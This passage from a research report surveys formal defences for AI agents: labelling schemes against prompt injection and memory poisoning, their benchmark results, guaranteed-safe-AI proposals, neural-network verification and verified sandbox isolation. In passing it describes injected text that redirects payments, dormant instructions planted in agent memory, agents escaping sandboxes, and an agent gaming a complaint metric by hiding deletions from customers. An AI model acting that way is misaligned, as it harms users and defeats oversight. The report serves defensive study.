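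They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. When a secret decides whether a branch runs, CaMeL relabels the variables that the branch changes only if the branch runs. If the program skips the branch, an unchanged variable can reveal the decision and still carry a public label. CaMeL also restarts failed programs from an outer loop that does not track labels, so each failure can leak a little more information.

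CaMeL has no proof that would have exposed these gaps, so Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. They proved noninterference in Lean for every LLMbda program that does not use endorsement, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. The theorems are about the same Lean interpreter that calls the model, so no separate implementation can differ from it. But the theorems treat all tools and data sources as part of the LLMbda program, whereas real ones are outside it.

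### FIDES: labels inside the agent loop

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft kept the usual agent loop in FIDES, so the model can still choose its next step after each result:

1. The system labels each tool result, and can label individual fields within it.
2. If a field has a stricter label than the conversation so far, the system stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
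3. The model can pass the variable to another tool by name, without reading what is in it.
4. If the model needs to know something about the contents, it can put a question to a separate model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
5. The model may also open a variable, but then the whole conversation takes on that variable's label.
6. Before each tool call, the system checks the label of the decision to make the call and the label of each argument.

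In the report example, the decision to send an email comes from the user and is trusted, but the variable holding the address is not, so the outcome is the same as in CaMeL.

FIDES can also limit how much information a model receives from untrusted text. Suppose the user wants the agent to create a calendar event if any recent email asks for a meeting. The separate model reads the emails and must answer yes or no. The main model reads this answer to decide what to do next, while the details of the meeting stay in another variable. An attacker can make the answer false, but a yes or no cannot carry an instruction such as "forward all emails". FIDES therefore records the answer's type in the answer's label, and a policy may accept a yes or no where it would reject free text.

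For secrets, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It covers data that passes directly from one place to another, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. They consider noninterference too restrictive because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible tool call once the agent had read a secret.

### Results on AgentDojo

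Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. For comparison, they also tested an ordinary agent with no checks and one with the same labels and policies but no variables. The percentages are for tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
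| Ordinary agent with checks | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The checks stopped every attack, and the variables recovered some of the lost tasks. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with checks, compared with 8 points for GPT-4o. The count of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence than it appears, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and someone labelling real data does not know in advance where attacks will come from. The count also depends on manual review, because AgentDojo's own scoring recorded some blocked calls as successful attacks.

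Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL by running the 16 banking tasks three times with each of two newer models. With the policy checks off, GPT-5.2 completed 66.7% of the runs and MiMo-v2.5 completed 70.8%. With the checks on, both completed 37.5%. Across both models, attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished without the checks, and in none of the 588 that finished with them. On this benchmark, the checks therefore reduced task completion by nearly half while stopping very few attacks. However, the attacks were not designed to get around CaMeL, and an attacker who knew how it worked would try attacks that only the labels can stop.

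An agent written in LLMbda did better on the same tasks. With GPT-5.2 and its checks always on, it completed 75% of them, and across three models attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. But it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planning model may endorse untrusted data in advance. Both successful attacks exploited such an endorsement by replacing a payment instruction in a file that the user had told the agent to follow. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are about 20 percentage points or more.

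*AutoDojo* (2026) covers three of AgentDojo's sections and adds newly generated attacks. Most attack success rates against CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, were below 3%, while the standard attacks succeeded about half the time against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash. When there was no attack, agents completed between about a quarter and two thirds of their tasks, depending on the defence and the model.

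Scores for work done during an attack are harder to interpret. In one example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the task is to pay a bill, and the planted text replaces the payment details in the file. An agent that ignores the attack still cannot pay the bill, so the benchmark counts the task as a failure.

### PerMIT: when the agent remembers

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. An attacker can use a web page to plant an instruction in these notes that takes effect weeks later, when the page is no longer in the conversation. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects the stored memory in a similar way to FIDES. The main model receives untrusted entries only as references, and a separate model without tools searches the entries. To read an entry or use it in a sensitive call, the agent must send it through a gate. The gate displays the exact value, its source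 and the user's original instruction, and a person or another model approves or rejects it.

They prove two theorems:

- Action integrity: every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value that the user has approved, character for character, for that tool.
- Reasoning integrity: suppose two runs have the same starting state, typed input, schedule and random choices, but any differences at all in their untrusted content. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both, the agent behaves the same in both.

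The second theorem is noninterference with one exception, because untrusted content can influence the agent only through what the gate displays. In symbols, with DT for the complete record of displays and decisions and Beh for the agent's operations, tool calls and replies:

```
DT(run 1) = DT(run 2)  ⇒  Beh(run 1) = Beh(run 2)
```

Lean has checked the core of both theorems for a single user. The theorems assume that the labels reflect the true sources, that stored entries never change and that the gate displays values faithfully. Jiang and colleagues also let users share entries that enough people have approved. For sharing, they offer simulations and written proofs, which they don't claim to have machine-checked. These proofs need further assumptions, such as how often reviewers notice a poisoned entry.

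Neither theorem guarantees that the user was right to approve something. An approval may also cover more than the user expects, because it lets a tool use a value for any purpose. If a user approves Bob's address for a lunch invitation, the agent may later email him the payroll without asking about the address again.

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that lie dormant in memory. Without a defence, up to 80% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the type of memory. With PerMIT and a language model at the gate, none succeeded. But even with a gate that approved everything, at most 10% succeeded, so this was a weak test of the gate's decisions. They did not test attacks designed to fool the models at the gate.

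### What the labels cost

Some tasks cannot be planned in advance because the next step depends on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues count 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks as this kind, but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. CaMeL's program can include branches only for outcomes that the planning model predicts. Jiang and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, on which CaMeL completed none. FIDES handles the cases where a yes or no, or a choice from a short list, is enough. PerMIT lets the agent change its plan after what it read has passed the gate. Labels don't help when the user's task is for the agent to follow whatever instructions a file contains.

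An "untrusted" label can also spread to everything the agent handles. In an ordinary agent loop, one web page is enough to taint the rest of the conversation. CaMeL avoids this by labelling each value separately, and FIDES by hiding values with strict labels in variables. Retries can also spread the label, because an error message may carry untrusted text to the planning model. The LLMbda agent addresses this by testing its plan on made-up tool results first, so the plan is finished before any real data arrives.

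Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an experimental version of FIDES that developers can already use. If they turn off the automatic hiding, a single untrusted bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. Forgetting to label a tool is more dangerous, because unlabeled tools count as trusted and public, so the checks will pass data that they should stop. Microsoft is considering making untrusted the default, which would be safer but would block more.

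The usual remedy for a blocked call is to ask the user for approval, but people who see many such requests start approving them without reading them. Microsoft admits that its prompts do not yet fully explain the labels behind a request. The LLMbda agent prompts the user less often because its planning model selects in advance what to endorse. Without this ability, its completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. PerMIT requires approval only once for each value and tool, and users who share approved entries can skip some requests. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing reduced the approvals each user had to give by an average of 2.36, or 38%. However, a poisoned entry that gets enough approvals reaches everyone without another check. Jiang and colleagues calculate that this would happen in at most 0.9% of attempts at the reviewer accuracy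 they assumed, but the risk rises if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

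## What a proof about an agent leaves unproved

An agent can do harm even when its code, its policy and its data labels are all correct. Suppose a company uses an agent to delete the data of former customers who ask for this. An employee tells the agent to delete the records of Anna Berg, who has written to the company. Two former customers have that name, with the numbers 4071 and 4017. The letter came from customer 4071, but the agent picks the other one:

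```
delete_records(customer = 4017)
```

### Three claims about one command

The routine behind this command has a proof that it deletes every record of the given customer and changes no others. The policy lets the agent delete records only from closed accounts, and for only one customer per request. Both accounts are closed, so the monitor allows the command. Data labels make no difference, because the company trusts both the employee, who gave the name, and its own database, which supplied the number.

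| Claim | In the example | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The code is correct | The routine deleted all records of customer 4017 and nothing else | Yes |
| Each action obeyed the policy | The account was closed, and the agent deleted one customer's records | Yes |
| The outcome was safe | Only the person who asked has lost her records | No |

The proofs of the first two claims are still valid, but neither is about the third. Someone who calls an agent "verified" could mean any of the three.

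A stricter policy could require an open deletion request under the customer's number. That would block this command if an employee had filed the letter under 4071. But if the employee had filed it under 4017 by mistake, the database would look exactly as it would if customer 4017 had written the letter. A monitor that checks only the command and the database must give the same result in both cases, so it will either allow a mistaken deletion or block a legitimate one.

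A claim about the outcome therefore depends on facts outside the computer, such as who wrote the letter and how often employees misfile letters. A world model describes such facts and how actions change them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that without a world model, a proof can relate a system's outputs to its inputs but not to what happens afterwards. Dantas and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2026 and found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for an agent's whole task.

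### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to build AI systems that come with such guarantees. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

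For the deletion agent, the world model might include the assumption that employees misfile at most one letter in 1,000. The specification might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance per request of deleting the records of someone who didn't ask. An agent that deletes records immediately fails, because its chance of a wrong deletion could be as high as one in 1,000. An agent that first writes to the customer on file and waits for confirmation could pass. If at most one in 1,000 customers contacted because of a misfiled letter would confirm by mistake, the chance of a wrong deletion is at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

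Both figures describe how people behave, which is hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can instead allow a range of behaviour, and the verifier can check that the specification holds for all of it. For example, the model could let a careless employee choose any customer with the right name. Such a model is easier to trust, but the specification becomes harder to meet.

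They rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. The options for the world model range from having none, through simulators learned from data, to models audited by experts or proved to agree with the laws of physics. Verifiers have 11 levels, starting with no quantitative guarantee and ad hoc tests. Only the top three levels give strong guarantees, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. The AI system can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can check it or its outputs.

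The guarantee is only as good as the model. Suppose there is a proof that the system stays safe for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate the real probability of staying safe as at least:

```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

If the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, the chance that it is right at every step is at least about 90% over 1,000 steps, but only about 37% over 10,000. An agent that runs all year therefore needs a much more accurate model than one that does a single task.

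In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made the stronger claim that proof is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In their view, people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely, and can require even an inscrutable AI to prove that an action is safe before taking it. This applies the idea of proof-carrying code to actions instead of programs. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed banning AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as selling drugs without them is already illegal.

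### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to symbols and rules, and nobody has a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology. He compares the proposal with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

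Dickson argues that to prove a machine that makes DNA to order can never produce anything harmful, one would have to predict what any given sequence does to a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, noting that biologists do not know what much of human RNA does.

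A commenter on Dickson's essay considers his objection unfair, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose machines that cannot make pathogens on a given list. Such a machine could check each order against the list, and proving that it never makes a listed pathogen would not require simulating a human body. But according to Dickson, Dalrymple and colleagues also hope, in the same paper, to prove a limit on the risk from any given sequence. His objection still applies to that broader aim, and a list cannot cover a pathogen that nobody has thought of.

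A model also has to start from the right facts, and some are hard to obtain. Dickson mentions that researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain. Other facts are easier to get, such as which Anna Berg wrote the letter, since somebody only has to ask her. Measurement is therefore a serious obstacle for claims about bodies and minds, but a much smaller one for many office tasks.

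Harm is hard to define even with a perfect model. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A customer may never miss old records, or may need them years later in a court case. If the company instead uses something easier to measure, such as complaints within 30 days, and trains an agent to keep complaints low, the agent may learn to delete customers' contact details so that they never find out their records were deleted. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once it becomes a target.

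*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel as saying that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This seems less of a worry in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that existing theories are very accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them.

They also argue more generally that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. The first point is convincing, but the second is not enough to show that a safety proof is possible. To carry out one plan, an AI only has to predict roughly what that plan will do, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything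 the AI might do, and people have to be able to check the model behind it.

Dickson's last objection is that even with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser, a buyer cannot easily tell whether the device on the bench matches the one in the proof or has hidden changes or faulty parts. The same is true of a chatbot on a remote server. Cryptographic systems such as FlashProve may eventually show which model produced an answer, but they cannot show that the answer was harmless.

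### Smaller claims

Supporters of proof can respond to these objections by claiming less, for example by proving an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Dickson objects only when people call such figures guarantees rather than estimates. The difference matters most for rare disasters, because there are few past cases to check the model's probabilities against.

Another approach is to stay within a narrow domain. Dalrymple and colleagues list modest goals, such as machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time. The software part of each is an ordinary verification problem, but the physical part still depends on the hardware.

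A third is to prove something about a safeguard and leave the agent's judgement out of it. In the deletion example, the company could replace permanent deletion with a 30-day archive, and prove that any command from the agent can be undone within that time:

```
for every customer c and every deletion of c's records in the last 30 days:
    restore(c) brings back exactly the records that were deleted
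```

Proving this requires only a model of the storage system, which is far easier to build than a model of customers and employees. The agent can still choose the wrong Anna Berg, but she gets her records back if somebody notices in time, which the theorem cannot guarantee.

Much recent work has moved towards computer security and verified software. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025) dropped "guaranteed safe AI" from its title, partly because the word "guarantee" does not suggest several imperfect layers of defence. It now favours easier and less controversial work on computer security. The main project in Tegmark (2026), *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, is Signal's code. According to the slides, people write the specifications and coding agents can write the proofs. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but does not consider it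 a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), led at first by Dalrymple. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to limit the risks from other AI agents, and to demonstrate it in fields such as energy or transport. ARIA hoped the demonstration would help build a consensus to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

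In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, now the programme's director, reports in its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and proof instead. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

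According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and now focuses on cybersecurity. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify critical software and others to attack it. As of November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power grid, water systems and air traffic control.

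The first-round projects on physical systems are continuing. One team, working on medicine supply, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses. This groundwork is useful, but the team is still some way from building an AI system that runs a supply chain with a proven limit on the risk.

ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress and does not say that modelling the world turned out to be too hard, so the changes do not settle the dispute with Dickson. The programme has moved its first demonstrations to software, where Dickson agrees that proof works. But the revised plan still includes languages for modelling uncertain physical systems, and lists power grids, medical devices and clinical trials as later applications.

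### Why not prove the language model safe?

Monitors and archives would matter less if somebody could prove that the model never outputs a harmful command. Language models are neural networks, a kind of program that researchers do prove things about. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons, using weights learned in training. A verifier tries to prove that a network's output has a given property for every input in a given set.

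The most common property is local robustness. A network that correctly recognises a picture of a stop sign is locally robust for that picture if it still recognises the sign as long as no pixel changes by more than a certain small amount. Other properties concern control systems, such as ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on a possible collision course.

Most verifiers calculate bounds layer by layer, much like interval analysis. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example with two inputs between −1 and 1:

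```
y₁ = x₁ + x₂
y₂ = x₁ − x₂
z  = y₁ + y₂
```

Here z is always 2 × x₁, so it cannot exceed 2. Simple intervals allow y₁ and y₂ to reach 2 at the same time, which gives a limit of 4 for z. This method therefore cannot prove that z stays below 3. Better methods express each bound in terms of the original inputs and find the exact limit.

Many neurons replace negative numbers with 0. If a neuron's value could be positive or negative, a verifier can either use an approximation, which may leave the answer unknown, or treat the two cases separately. Each such neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could in principle produce 2³⁰⁰. Verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

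In July 2026, an annual competition compared 13 neural-network verifiers on machines with at most one graphics processor, which had up to 24 GB of memory. The problems included ACAS Xu, whose networks have about 13,000 parameters each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million. The verifiers cannot necessarily solve every problem about a network in the competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural-network verification an open problem.

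Memory is one limit on proofs about neural networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with more than a billion weights, using 13.5 GB on each of two processors, but the network had only one hidden layer. On deeper networks, the same way of dividing the work made the bounds much looser. They were practically exact with two layers of 256 neurons but off by up to 792 with six layers. A different way of dividing the work kept the bounds exact and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. It also let them complete a proof about a larger image classifier from the 2024 competition.

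These proofs have their own trusted base. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the real network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs or outputs missed the specification slightly, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Under the 2026 rules, the input must meet the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output misses by a tiny margin still earns full points, but it no longer counts as evidence against a tool that proved the property. Borderline results can still depend on the software that runs the network.

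Language models are hard to verify partly because they have billions of parameters or more, and partly because their input is text, which can vary enormously. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one of them. Verification becomes manageable only if the texts follow a pattern that a formula can describe, and people's messages to agents seldom do.

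The other difficulty is deciding what to prove. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) stresses that correctness needs a precise mathematical definition before anyone can verify it. Nobody has such a definition for "requests only harmless commands". Local robustness has one, but proving it would not have saved Anna Berg's records, because a model that chooses the wrong customer, 4017, however the employee words the request is still robust.

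For simple tasks, researchers can sometimes replace the network with a program that is easier to verify. In his talk, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool extracted its method as a Python program, and Dafny then proved that the method works for all numbers, including those outside the training data. The proof applies to the extracted program, so a user who wants its guarantee would have to run that program instead of the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and nobody has extracted a readable program that does everything a language model does.

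### Verified isolation

If nobody can prove what the model will request, it makes sense to limit what any request can reach. One way is to run the agent in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. A program called a hypervisor divides the real computer into virtual machines and controls which memory and devices each can use. A bug in the hypervisor could let an agent reach the rest of the computer, so the hypervisor is a good candidate for proof.

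NOVA is a small hypervisor for critical systems. Its developer, BlueRock, specified it formally and proved it correct, and released the specifications and proofs in late 2025, as *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* reports. For isolation, the part that matters is a guarantee of roughly this form:

```
for every valid configuration C and every program P in a virtual machine:
    P can use only the memory and devices that C gives to that machine
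```

The guarantee holds for any program P, including an agent that is trying to escape, so it does not depend on the language model. There is also some practical evidence that verified isolation works. In the HACMS project, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, specialists attacked real systems that used verified components such as seL4. According to Ammann, the components withstood the attacks, including on a helicopter with people on board. However, as with seL4, a proof of this kind usually leaves out timing and other side channels.

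The theorem holds for every valid configuration C, so it doesn't show that C is a sensible choice. The deletion agent needs the customer database to do its job, so the company connects the agent's virtual machine to the database. The command to delete the wrong records goes through that connection, and the hypervisor correctly allows it. The theorem would also hold if somebody connected a test machine to the open internet by mistake. In 2026, agents under test reached the systems of real organisations because people had misconfigured the tests.

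Engineers can check a configuration separately. For instance, a solver could confirm that no route leads from a test machine to any address on a list of live systems. Somebody still has to check that the list is complete and that the network is wired as the configuration describes.
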